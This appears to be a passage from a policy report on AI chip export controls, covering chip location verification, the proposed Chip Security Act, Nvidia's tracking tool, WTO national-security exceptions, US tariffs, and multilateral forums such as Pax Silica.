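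The 72 chips in the Shanghai rack could not have replied to Singapore in less than 38 milliseconds, because the two cities are about 3,800 kilometres apart. If BIS had registered the rack to its Malaysian customer and set a deadline for the first reply, slow replies or silence could have prompted a visit months before the rack was found. Without the register and the deadline, the check would not have prompted a visit, because it cannot follow chips during shipping and storage.

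The method also does not address remote access, because a chip in Malaysia can pass every test while serving a developer in Shenzhen. It relies on the chip's key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location, for example by having a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in China. An attacker who controls a landmark server could also falsify the timings.

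Location checks would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the low-level software that runs on the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. At $30,000 to $50,000 per installed processor, even the top estimate for the servers would buy about 250 to 420 processors a year.

### How ready the technology is

Studies disagree about whether verification methods are ready, partly because they assume different opponents. Scher and Thiergart wrote about treaties that a major state might try to break, and thought in 2024 that most methods still needed years of research. Avellar and Grunewald are mainly concerned with smugglers, who may give up if cheating becomes expensive enough. Engineers have already demonstrated a basic location check on Nvidia's H100.

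Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. Circuits that count a chip's computations, for instance, would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Ansari argues that hardware only has to reveal tampering, as seals on nuclear material do, not make it impossible. That standard is reasonable for export controls if someone inspects the hardware.

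### The Chip Security Act

The US House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. In June the bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, proposed a longer text for the defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) sets these deadlines, shown here with an assumed signing date.

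| Time after signing | Requirement | Date if signed on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 210 days | The Commerce Department reports to Congress on which mechanisms it will propose | 29 July 2027 |
| 270 days | It publishes draft rules | 27 September 2027 |
| One year | Exported AI chips must have a security mechanism | 31 December 2027 |
| Two years | It reports on possible stronger mechanisms | 31 December 2028 |

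Measures other than trackers can count as a "security mechanism" in this text, including regular on-site audits and reply-time checks. A statement from an American-headquartered company that all its chips are accounted for also counts, provided the company keeps secure control of them. A foreign company can make such a statement only if the Commerce Secretary finds it reliable. The Commerce Department may vary the requirements by region and company, and may keep a record of the location and current user of each exported chip.

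The bill also calls for recommendations on loosening export controls for chips with these mechanisms, which is its clearest statement of the bargain. But it only requires the department to consider the idea, so a buyer would have to accept the checks without any promise of more chips.

The bill, like the MATCH Act, is now in the defence package, which Congress had not passed by 6 December 2026. Eastland reports that the agreed version would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

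### Nvidia's position

Nvidia resisted this kind of oversight until recently. In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and an industry group that included Nvidia called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia was building a tool that could track chips at the time.

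Customers install the tool, a program called Fleet Intelligence, on their servers to send data about their chips to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that it works on three generations of chip but can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H200.

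In November 2026 Nvidia began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all non-American "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It also promised physical checks after delivery.

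The change came days before Huang testified in the Senate, and it is still modest. The tool covers just over 100,000 processors, less than a fifth of the number at SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for companies that fail to comply. A smuggler could presumably leave the program off, so the tool's effect depends largely on whether Nvidia notices and stops selling to that customer. But now that Nvidia requires tracking from its own customers, it can no longer argue convincingly that tracking is infeasible.

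### Objections

Many buyers worry that a chip that can report its location could also let someone switch it off or spy on its owner. China complained about the security of Nvidia's H20 chip two months after the Chip Security Act was introduced. Huizenga's text states that it does not direct officials to require a kill switch, a geographic lock or physical changes to hardware, but it leaves the Commerce Department's other powers intact, so it does not forbid officials from seeking such features in other ways. Even software that only reports location gives attackers another target. Customers can examine the open-source program that Nvidia installs, but its code does not show them what Nvidia does with the data.

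Sovereignty is a broader concern. A government that bought chips for its tax office might have to send one to the American embassy at two days' notice, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest making the first requests in high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. An American register of every exported chip would also give Washington a detailed picture of other countries' computing power, an example of what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. Washington could soften this objection by sharing the data, starting with the list of Nvidia's buyers that Malaysia has requested.

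Compliance costs more per chip for small buyers. If audits, guards and reports cost each buyer $1 million a year, an operator with 100,000 chips pays $10 per chip, while a country that owns 2,000 chips for its public services pays $500 per chip. Shared auditors or lighter rules for small clusters would reduce the difference.

Buyers also have little say in the rules. Huizenga's text requires officials to consult companies in the chip supply chain, technical experts, universities and federal agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. The government that writes the standards can also withdraw the reward for meeting them, as it did with the data centre scheme. Buyers would have more reason to invest in security if the standard came with a fixed term or a right of appeal.

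### Who could certify compliance

BIS has the legal authority to inspect data centres worldwide but too few staff to do it. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little. Nvidia knows its products best, but it loses business whenever it reports a customer. Private auditors could do much of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. Auditors whom data centres choose and pay also have a reason to be lenient, though BIS could reduce that problem by assigning the auditors itself.

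Host governments can send officials into any building on their territory, while foreign auditors need permission. But host governments also have an interest in approving their own data centres. It might work better for local officials to provide access and for auditors from another country to check the chips. Huizenga's text would allow this, since the Commerce Secretary could accept a foreign body's statements as reliable. Singapore is a plausible first candidate because it is already discussing "trusted access" with Washington and its police have experience with server fraud. An international inspectorate would be more neutral, but governments would first have to create one by treaty.

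### Building the checks in Taiwan and South Korea

As a foundry, TSMC cannot add a location check to an Nvidia processor on its own, and Huizenga's text reflects this by exempting manufacturers that do not also design the chips. Ansari describes a proposal to put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But the blocks would stop the chip from working without a valid licence, which is what many buyers fear.

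Producers in Taiwan could more easily keep records. TSMC and the packaging firms could register each finished processor, and server makers could record which processors went into which rack and who bought it. Gigabyte's serial numbers linked the Shanghai rack to Malaysia. Server makers could also fit a separate security processor beside existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of this processor in under two years.

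South Korean companies have a smaller opportunity. Samsung could in principle add an identity circuit to the logic chip in its HBM4 memory, but the processor's designer would still have to write software that used it.

Taiwan could also make registration or a location check a condition of each export licence when it adds AI servers to its export control list. South Korea could set similar conditions under its 2024 amendment, if it agreed on the controls with a group of partners. Either government would then have a say in a standard that Washington now writes alone. Chinese buyers would hardly trust a Taiwanese check more than an American one, but buyers in Brazil or Malaysia might, especially if companies in two countries each held part of the key needed to change a chip's security software, so that neither government could secretly order a change.

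## Trade rules and export restrictions

If Taiwan made a location check a condition of its server exports, it would be restricting exports, as the United States does when it requires a licence for an AI chip. World trade law generally forbids such restrictions, but it has hardly affected chip controls so far, because governments can invoke national security and a government that loses a case can stop the ruling from becoming binding.

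### The ban on export restrictions

The main treaty on trade in goods is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers. Article XI:1 prohibits members from limiting imports or exports through quotas, licences or similar measures. It does not prohibit taxes, so a government may usually tax chip exports but may not limit their quantity. Article I:1, the "most-favoured-nation" rule, requires each member to treat all other members' trade as well as it treats any other country's.

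In 1986 Japan promised the United States that its companies would stop selling chips too cheaply, including in third countries. Japanese officials asked exporters not to sell below cost, monitored their prices and took up to three months to issue some export licences. The European Community complained, and in 1988 a GATT panel found that the price requests and monitoring restricted exports illegally, even though the requests were not legally binding. It found that the licence delays were illegal too. By that strict standard, nearly every chip export control needs an exception to be lawful.

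A WTO ruling can lead a country to drop export restrictions. In 2014 China lost a case brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan against its export quotas on rare earths, and it dropped the quotas in early 2015. But China had defended them as conservation measures, not security measures, and the WTO's appeals court was still functioning then.

### The national security exception

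Article XXI(b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in three situations:

- the action relates to nuclear materials
- it relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment
- the member takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations"

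Governments disagree about how much of the clause the words "which it considers" apply to. If they apply to all of it, each state decides for itself whether it meets the clause's conditions. Russia argued this when Ukraine challenged Russian limits on goods crossing Russia's territory, and the United States agreed that a panel could not review such a decision.

In 2019 the panel rejected that reading. It reasoned that the three situations would limit nothing if each state could decide for itself whether they existed (report reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025, *International Trade Law Through the Cases*). The panel also cited the 1947 drafting talks, where the American delegate warned that too wide an exception "would permit anything under the sun".

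The panel then asked whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed or latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It also checked that Russia had acted during the emergency. A state may define its own security interests, but it must do so in good faith and explain them more fully the further the situation is from armed conflict. The measure must also be a plausible way to protect those interests, but the state decides whether it is necessary. The panel found that Russia had met all the requirements.

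Later WTO panels were less lenient. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency in its relations with Qatar, but found no plausible link between the country's security and its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022 four panels ruled against American tariffs on steel and aluminium, according to the Third World Network. Later that month another panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese. It interpreted "emergency" as a breakdown or near-breakdown in international relations, and counted the largely unchanged trade with Hong Kong against the United States.

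### Testing two chip controls

No panel has ruled on AI chip controls. The table applies the tests to the American controls on sales to China and the licence requirement Washington imposed on Malaysia in November 2026.

| Test | Chips for China | Chips for Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Does the measure restrict exports? | Yes, because officials can refuse a licence | Yes, for the same reason |
| Does it discriminate? | Yes, because most German buyers need no licence for the same chip | Yes |
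| Do the goods supply a military establishment? | Arguable | Weak, unless the chips are likely to reach China's military |
| Is there a war or emergency? | Probably under the 2019 reading, doubtful under the 2022 one | Not with Malaysia, but tension with China might count |
| Is the security interest clear? | Yes, military uses of AI | Yes, diversion to China |
| Could the measure plausibly protect it? | Yes, though commercial conditions weaken the case | Yes, though the exemption for American-owned buyers weakens it |
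| Is the measure necessary? | Washington decides | Washington decides |

The military supply clause is largely untested, because panels have decided the recent cases on the war and emergency clause. The 2019 panel noted that "relating to" requires a close and genuine relationship between a measure and its aim. A ban on sales to a Chinese army laboratory would pass easily, but whether a ban on sales to every Chinese company would pass depends on how broadly a panel read the word "indirectly" in the clause.

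Washington's licences would weaken its case on the emergency test. By May 2026 it had approved the sale of almost 880,000 AI chips to China, which makes it hard to argue that relations between the two countries have broken down. However, the 2022 panel accepted that an emergency need not involve the two countries in the dispute. The United States could therefore cite Russia's war in Ukraine or its own war in Iran, but it would have to explain how a licence for a Malaysian cloud company relates to either war.

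A panel could accept the basic export control and still reject the commercial conditions attached to it. The 2019 panel called relabelling a trade interest as a security interest a glaring example of bad faith. The January 2026 rule on the H200 could face this objection because it protects American customers' place in the queue, as could the House text of the MATCH Act, which protects American toolmakers' lead over competitors in allied countries.

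### China's complaint

China challenged the American chip controls at the WTO on 12 December 2022, two months after Washington issued them. *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* quotes Chinese diplomats saying the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains". The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists claims under Articles I and XI of the GATT and under the WTO agreements on services, investment and intellectual property.

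A dispute begins with consultations, and the complainant can request a panel if the consultations fail to settle the matter within 60 days. China could have requested one from 10 February 2023. The American case page still lists the dispute as pending and shows no filing after 9 February 2023.

Taiwan asked to join the WTO consultations because its companies earned 26% of the world's chip revenue in 2021. María Pagán, then the American ambassador to the WTO, agreed, but repeated that the organisation cannot review security matters (Pagán, 2023). She refused a similar request from Russia. According to the Taipei Times, joining has usually meant "sitting on the sidelines", so Taiwan had little influence on the case even though it makes most of the controlled chips.

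China probably stopped there for several reasons. It could not have enforced a victory, and a strict reading of the exception would also have threatened its own export licences for gallium, germanium and rare earths. It also has other remedies under its Foreign Trade Law, which lets the government investigate foreign trade barriers itself and respond with tariffs, import bans or limits on investment, according to Geopolitechs.

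### South Korea's complaint

The WTO set up a panel on 29 July 2020 to hear South Korea's case against Japan's 2019 restrictions on three chipmaking chemicals, according to Kim's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO*. South Korea argued that the licences caused unnecessary delays, uncertainty and costs. The 1988 ruling on Japan's slow licensing of chip exports would have helped South Korea, but Japan could have relied on the security exception. ASIL's *New WTO Ruling on National Security in Qatar-Saudi Arabia Case* predicted that the 2020 Saudi ruling would influence the outcome.

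The panel never ruled on South Korea's complaint. In March 2023 Japan's trade ministry, METI, announced that South Korea had improved its export control system and that Japan would relax the restrictions. South Korea agreed to withdraw the complaint. Asia Economy's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials* attributes the change to improved relations and a summit between the two countries. The complaint gave South Korea a concession to offer in those talks, but by then the restrictions had lasted nearly four years.

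### Appeals that nobody can hear

Under WTO rules, members adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless one side appeals, and an appealed report cannot become binding until the appeal ends. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal. The United States has blocked new appointments for years, arguing that the body exceeded its powers, and the body has had too few members since December 2019. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the case unresolved indefinitely.

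In January 2023, the United States appealed the ruling in the Hong Kong labelling case to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which it had paralysed. Chaisse and Olaoye (2023), in *United States—Origin Marking Requirement*, suggest that such an appeal may be self-contradictory. Washington had already indicated that it would ignore the ruling, saying "we will not cede our judgment" on security (Fortune, 2022). A working Appellate Body would not have changed that, but it could have let Hong Kong retaliate lawfully.

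US allies that copy American export controls into their own law take on a legal risk that the United States avoids. The EU, China and Japan have joined an arrangement that replaces the WTO's Appellate Body with arbitration in disputes among its members, but the United States has not. China could therefore obtain a binding ruling if it challenged the Dutch licences for ASML's machines or Japan's controls on chipmaking equipment, but not if it brought the same complaint against the United States. China has not brought such a case against the Netherlands or Japan, perhaps because it can retaliate faster on its own.

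### Trade deals and export controls

While the WTO has been stalled, the United States has negotiated terms on chips country by country. The main texts are recent, and several are statements of intent rather than treaties.

| Partner | Text | What the partner promised | What Washington offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Joint statement, August 2025 | To buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and work towards security requirements in line with American ones | Help with chip exports once the requirements are in place, and a 15% ceiling on chip tariffs |
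| Japan | Joint statement, September 2025 | $550 billion of investment | Chip tariffs no higher than other countries pay |
| Malaysia | Trade agreement, October 2025 | To align with American export controls | A lower general tariff |
| South Korea | Joint fact sheet, November 2025 | $350 billion of investment | Chip tariffs no worse than those of a comparable exporter, in practice Taiwan |
| Taiwan | Memorandum and trade agreement, January and February 2026 | $250 billion of company investment, as much again in credit, and tighter export controls | No tariff on chips within a quota, and at most 15% above it |

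At $30,000 to $50,000 per installed processor, the EU's $40 billion would pay for roughly 800,000 to 1.3 million processors, more than its planned gigafactories would hold. The European Commission cannot adopt export controls for the whole EU, so it could not deliver the promised security requirements by itself. The American offer to help with exports would also make little difference, because most EU buyers need no licence.

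The Malaysian clause is the most direct exchange of market access for export controls. It commits Malaysia to follow rules that the United States can change without consulting it. A year after signing, Malaysia was on the US list of countries that need licences.

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose the general tariffs that these deals had reduced. This removed Malaysia's main reward and left the agreement's standing unclear. The ruling did not affect tariffs under other laws, including the one on chips, and the administration used those laws to threaten new ones. In July 2026 it imposed duties of 10% to 12.5% on 60 economies for failing to stop trade in goods made with forced labour, according to *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs* (Hsiao, 2026).

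On 25 November Washington proposed further tariffs on 14 trading partners that it accused of building too much industrial capacity, but said it would respect the ceilings in existing deals. Taiwan expects to keep its 15% rate, according to *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* in The Straits Times. South Korea's rate also stayed at 15%, but Washington warned it could rise to 25%.

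The American report's main complaint was about South Korean chip plants. It criticised a $450 billion private investment plan with government support and a new pledge of $530 billion over 20 years, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea retains 15 percent tariff cap for now*. But chips are exempt from the proposed tariffs, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*. The penalty for building chip plants at home would therefore fall on South Korea's other exports, such as cars. Seoul has said it will go ahead with its four new plants.

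### Tariffs on chips

Several American tariffs now affect the chip supply chain. The table shows their status on 6 December 2026.

| Tariff | Status | Effect on chips |
|---|---|---|
| 25% on certain advanced chips | In force since January 2026 | Exempts chips for American data centres |
| Broader chip tariffs | Under consideration | Could reach servers and chipmaking machines |
| Forced-labour duties of 10–12.5% | In force since 24 July 2026 | Fall on Asian electronics and assembly exporters, among others |
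| Industrial capacity tariffs | Proposed, with a final decision due by 11 March 2027 | Exempt chips, servers and most chipmaking machines, except from China |
| Tariff on Chinese chips | 0% until 23 June 2027, then a rate not yet set, according to EY (2025) | Could discourage use of older Chinese chips |
| 15% on polysilicon, the raw material for wafers | Due to start on 4 December 2026 | Offers exemptions to chip firms that invest in the United States, according to Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan sees limited chip impact from new US polysilicon tariff* |

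The 25% US tariff applies mainly to chips bound for China. Nvidia must send the H200 through the United States for testing before selling it in China, so the chip incurs the tariff on entry. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the tariff raises money from these export sales by taxing the chips when they are first imported.

Most other AI chips avoid the tariff. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) lists seven exempt uses, including repairs, research, start-ups and data centres. *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that $143.2 billion of processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026, almost entirely free of the tariff. A 25% duty on them would have been about $36 billion.

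The tariff exemption for data centres is under review. The Commerce Department was due to report on it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August. An industry association estimated that removing the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and cause companies to cancel, delay or move abroad about $450 billion of planned capacity. The association represents large technology companies that benefit from the exemption, but tariffs would clearly push data centres out of the United States, since no American tariff applies to a processor shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. Export licences limit how many of these data centres Malaysia or Brazil could attract.

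#### Where companies build

Tariff relief gives producers a strong reason to build in the United States. The Taiwanese memorandum lets a company import up to 2.5 times the capacity of a new American plant duty-free during construction, and 1.5 times afterward. A company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month could therefore import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month at first and 30,000 later, and would have to keep building to keep the larger allowance.

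In September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not pay chip duties and that others should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). The News International's *US chip tariffs risk South Korea standoff* (2026) describes the pressure this puts on South Korean firms, which have also promised to build in South Korea.

Tariffs have had little effect on Taiwanese chipmakers so far because they mostly sell to assemblers, and their customers have to work out the tariff on the finished product, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*. Some of their suppliers are expanding in the United States anyway. GlobalWafers, a Taiwanese wafer maker, has signed its largest contract ever, a ten-year deal with Micron, helped by its new plant in Texas.

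### Proposals for better rules

The most ambitious reform would let WTO panels review security measures and make their rulings enforceable. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free trade, argues that otherwise "the exceptions will become the rules". USTR argues that the trading system keeps its credibility by staying out of security matters. In the Hong Kong case, Brazil, the EU and Singapore largely supported the 2019 panel's definition of an emergency, so several chip hosts and producers would probably accept review. The United States would not, and it can block any reform because WTO members decide by consensus, so more modest changes have a better chance.

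#### Notice before new controls

GATT members agreed in 1982 that governments should tell each other about security measures as fully as possible, and the WTO's services agreement has a similar rule. Neither requires advance notice. Governments have good reason not to give public notice, because Chinese buyers stocked up on equipment in the months before the Dutch and Japanese controls. Confidential notice to partner governments would avoid much of this problem. Washington already accepts the principle in the MATCH Act, which would give allies months to respond, so it could plausibly agree to a shorter period for host countries such as Malaysia.

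#### Compensation

WTO law allows a complaint against a lawful measure that deprives another member of a benefit it could reasonably expect. The member that loses such a case may keep its measure but should offer some adjustment in return. The United States has pointed to this type of complaint as the proper remedy for security measures. The remedy suits export controls badly, because countries negotiated in trade talks for the right to sell to each other, and a chip control takes away the chance to buy.

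Compensating Malaysia need not take a large sum. In CIMB's worst case, the country would lose 0.19 percentage points of growth, which is just under RM4 billion (about $1 billion) in an economy of roughly RM2 trillion. Washington could afford that, but a payment would invite claims from every other country on its lists. It could more easily accept compensation in chips, such as a guaranteed annual allowance for local companies.

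#### Exemptions for partners

States that rely on the security exception already grant exemptions, so they would accept these more readily than other reforms. The December 2024 rules exempted 33 countries from some American controls on machines. But governments can withdraw exemptions, as South Korean chipmakers and operators of foreign data centres have learned. Chatham House argues that allies need a consistent position from Washington, because its changes disrupt their industrial planning. Published criteria and a period of notice before withdrawal would help, but Washington would lose some bargaining power by agreeing to them.

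#### Limits on extraterritorial reach

Ending claims of authority over foreign machines is the change the Dutch government wants most and the one the United States is least likely to accept, since those claims let it act when an ally refuses. China has given itself a similar power and would be unlikely to give it up alone. Both might accept a narrower rule under which a state does not apply its own controls when the exporting country already controls the same item. The United States followed that rule in 2024 when it gave up its claim over ASML's older immersion machines. The rule would spare companies from needing two licences for one sale, but allies would still have to match American policy.

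## Multilateral forums and proposed agreements

Governments would have to agree on what to control before they could spare companies a second licence for the same machine. No forum today both includes all the main countries in the AI chip supply chain and has the power to bind them. The table compares the forums that deal with chips in some way.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Binding force | What third countries gain |
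|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42, including the United States and Russia but not China | Consensus | None until members change their own laws | A common list, and a veto for members |
| EU dual-use list | 27 member states | Member states accept commitments, and the Commission then adds the items unless Parliament or the Council objects | Law throughout the EU | Common controls that no outside government can block |
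| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026 | No voting procedure | None | Help with buying American AI products, and perhaps investment |
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU | Consensus | None | Shared information, for members |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Majority vote | None | A vote for every member |
| US–China talks | The two powers | Both must agree | Varies by deal | No seat |

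Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but belongs to none of these forums, although it takes part in Pax Silica as a partner.

The G7 and the UN have done little about chips. In 2024, G7 ministers set up a contact group on semiconductors to exchange information about shortages, research and subsidies, but only Japan among the four main producing countries is a G7 member. In 2021, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution urging states not to keep export restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. Most Western governments voted against it, and it changed no export law. The US–China talks have had more effect. A 2025 deal restarted shipments from the Dongguan plant of Nexperia, a Dutch company, although the Netherlands was not a party to the deal.

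### The Wassenaar Arrangement and national lists

Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block a new entry on its control lists, because decisions require consensus. The arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had kept technology from the Soviet bloc, and its founders deliberately admitted Russia. Russia's membership became a serious problem after its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the European Commission referred in January 2024 to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

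The Wassenaar Arrangement still works for less contentious items. The latest EU list includes decisions that its members took in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. For more contentious items, some members began to adopt the same controls in national law without waiting for a collective decision. Several did so for quantum computers in 2024, and that September the United States waived its licence requirement for exporting some items to countries with matching controls.

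Separate national lists create gaps inside the EU's single market, so a Dutch company could need a licence for a machine that a German company could export freely. The Commission can change the common EU list, but only to reflect commitments member states have accepted under international arrangements or treaties. The member states therefore accepted further commitments outside the consensus decisions, first on 23 May 2025 and again on 15 April 2026, and the Commission added the items to a new "500 series" of EU-only entries. The second group took effect on 20 November 2026. When Allen and Goldston compared allies' laws in March 2025, only individual member states could go beyond the agreed lists. The EU can now do so as a whole if its members agree, though national authorities still issue the licences.

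The first group of entries covered chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The second adds data centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the logic chips in square millimetres

A chip with a TPP of 3,000 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, so it needs a licence. If the designer spread the same performance over 600 square millimetres, the density would be 5.0 and the chip would not need one. This stops working for faster chips, because a lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once. A data centre processor made as a single piece of silicon therefore needs a licence once its TPP reaches about 5,080 (858 × 5.92), however the designer lays it out.

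The figures of 1,600 and 5.92 also appear in the American chip rule of October 2023. The EU has thus adopted part of the American standard through a procedure in which neither the United States nor Russia has a vote. The new entries also cover some chipmaking equipment, including tools that deposit molybdenum or ruthenium one atomic layer at a time.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* counts 25 signatories by August 2026, and 35 signatories of a separate statement on AI opportunity.

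The Netherlands attended the founding Pax Silica summit but did not sign, and in early 2026 it was still resisting American requests to do so, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* listed it as a member at the time of the June summit. Taiwan attended that summit as a non-signatory, as 何 reported. A likely reason is that most signatories do not formally recognise it.

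The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026, citing better coordination with trusted partners and new opportunities for European business (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, written while the EU was still only a guest, argued that Washington preferred to deal with European countries one at a time and that 27 separate industrial policies weakened Europe's position. The EU is no longer only a guest, but its signature does not give the Commission any power over ASML's export licences.

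#### What the signatories agreed

The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no duties, deadlines or penalties. Signatories "encourage" partnerships, "seek" solutions and "intend" to cooperate more closely. It mentions semiconductors once, in a list that also includes software, logistics and energy. On export controls, signatories recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies", so each government keeps its own. The declaration comes closest to a promise for countries that want chips when it says signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology.

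The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a paragraph recalling President Trump's call for American leadership in economic diplomacy, but the copy on the Lithuanian government's website omits that paragraph.

India signed the Pax Silica in February 2026. It had a particular reason to do so, because the AI Diffusion Rule had put it in the middle group of countries, whose access to chips was capped. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, contrasts that cap with the new offer of access and notes that the offer did not yet carry a licensing requirement. Signatories also receive a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products, but the Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies appear to be ineligible to join the consortia that sell those products under the related American export programme.

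On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants (Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States) signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints it. They agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect and called protecting them a "shared endeavor". They also decided to set up working groups. Five have been proposed, including one on supply chains and one on technology security. They did not agree on a common control list or binding restrictions.

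凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the AI supply chain security declaration within days, but some EU governments feared the American rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to regulate. China's foreign ministry objected to "small circles" drawn on ideological lines.

The day after the Pax Silica signing, BIS released its rule on data centres, which tightened licensing for Singapore, the UAE and some Israeli chip designers. The Elcano Royal Institute had interpreted Pax Silica as dividing countries into "allies", who would have priority in a crisis, and "clients", who could buy chips on Washington's terms. Signing did not get these three countries treated as allies, because Washington based the licences on where it thought chips might leak.

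#### What Pax Silica has delivered

Bean supports the Pax Silica initiative but writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it has produced "few tangible outcomes to date". The table shows the main projects.

| Project | Plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Fund | $250 million in American foreign aid, with private and sovereign wealth money | Announced in March 2026; no public record shows how much the government has spent |
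| Pax Pass | Up to $50 million for a system to verify and speed up cargo, starting in Panama | Applications closed on 20 August; no confirmed award by 17 November |
| Philippine economic security zone | A 16.2 km² site for chip and AI industries | Announced in April 2026; company partnerships not yet final |
| Foundry School | AI training courses with Stanford University | One of the few results that Bean counts |

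The information on the fund and Pax Pass comes from Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), which notes that an announced intention is not the same as money Congress has approved. The $250 million fund is also small for this industry, enough to buy roughly one EUV machine.

Pax Pass could matter more for chip controls, because Bean expects the system's tracking data could help officials enforce them. The system would check cryptographic records of each shipment, estimate its risk and let trusted cargo through faster. But companies had only eight days to apply, and Panama is far from the routes through Malaysia, Thailand and Singapore in the smuggling cases. Bean notes that a second phase would include India and Indonesia.

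The Philippine project offers a third country the most. Officials told a Senate hearing in August 2026 to expect about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. That is $350,000 per job, while advanced chip factories usually cost several million, so the forecast makes sense only if most of the work is in assembly, packaging and other simpler manufacturing.

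Critics say that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that Canada and Mexico are absent. Bean replies that its loose structure lets Washington work with each partner on what that partner does best. The loose structure also makes it easy to join, but it leaves members with no commitment to invoke when Washington changes its policy, as Singapore found.

### Four proposed agreements

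Several proposals would give governments firmer commitments. Some aim to use the supply chain to hold back China, and others to make AI development safer, to stop it, or to give smaller countries more say.

| Proposal | Who must join | Who can block it | How members check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller export-control group | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan for machines, plus South Korea for memory and Taiwan for chips | Any country that supplies an item alone | National licence and customs records |
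| Secure Chips Agreement | The same five countries | Any of the five | An international agency, a chip registry and audits |
| Agreement to halt dangerous AI development | The United States and China first, then nearly everyone | The United States or China | Tracking of new chips, monitored data centres and intelligence |
| Coalition of middle powers | At least two producing countries with different specialities | Any key member that makes its own deal with Washington | Members' own trade data |

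### A smaller export-control group

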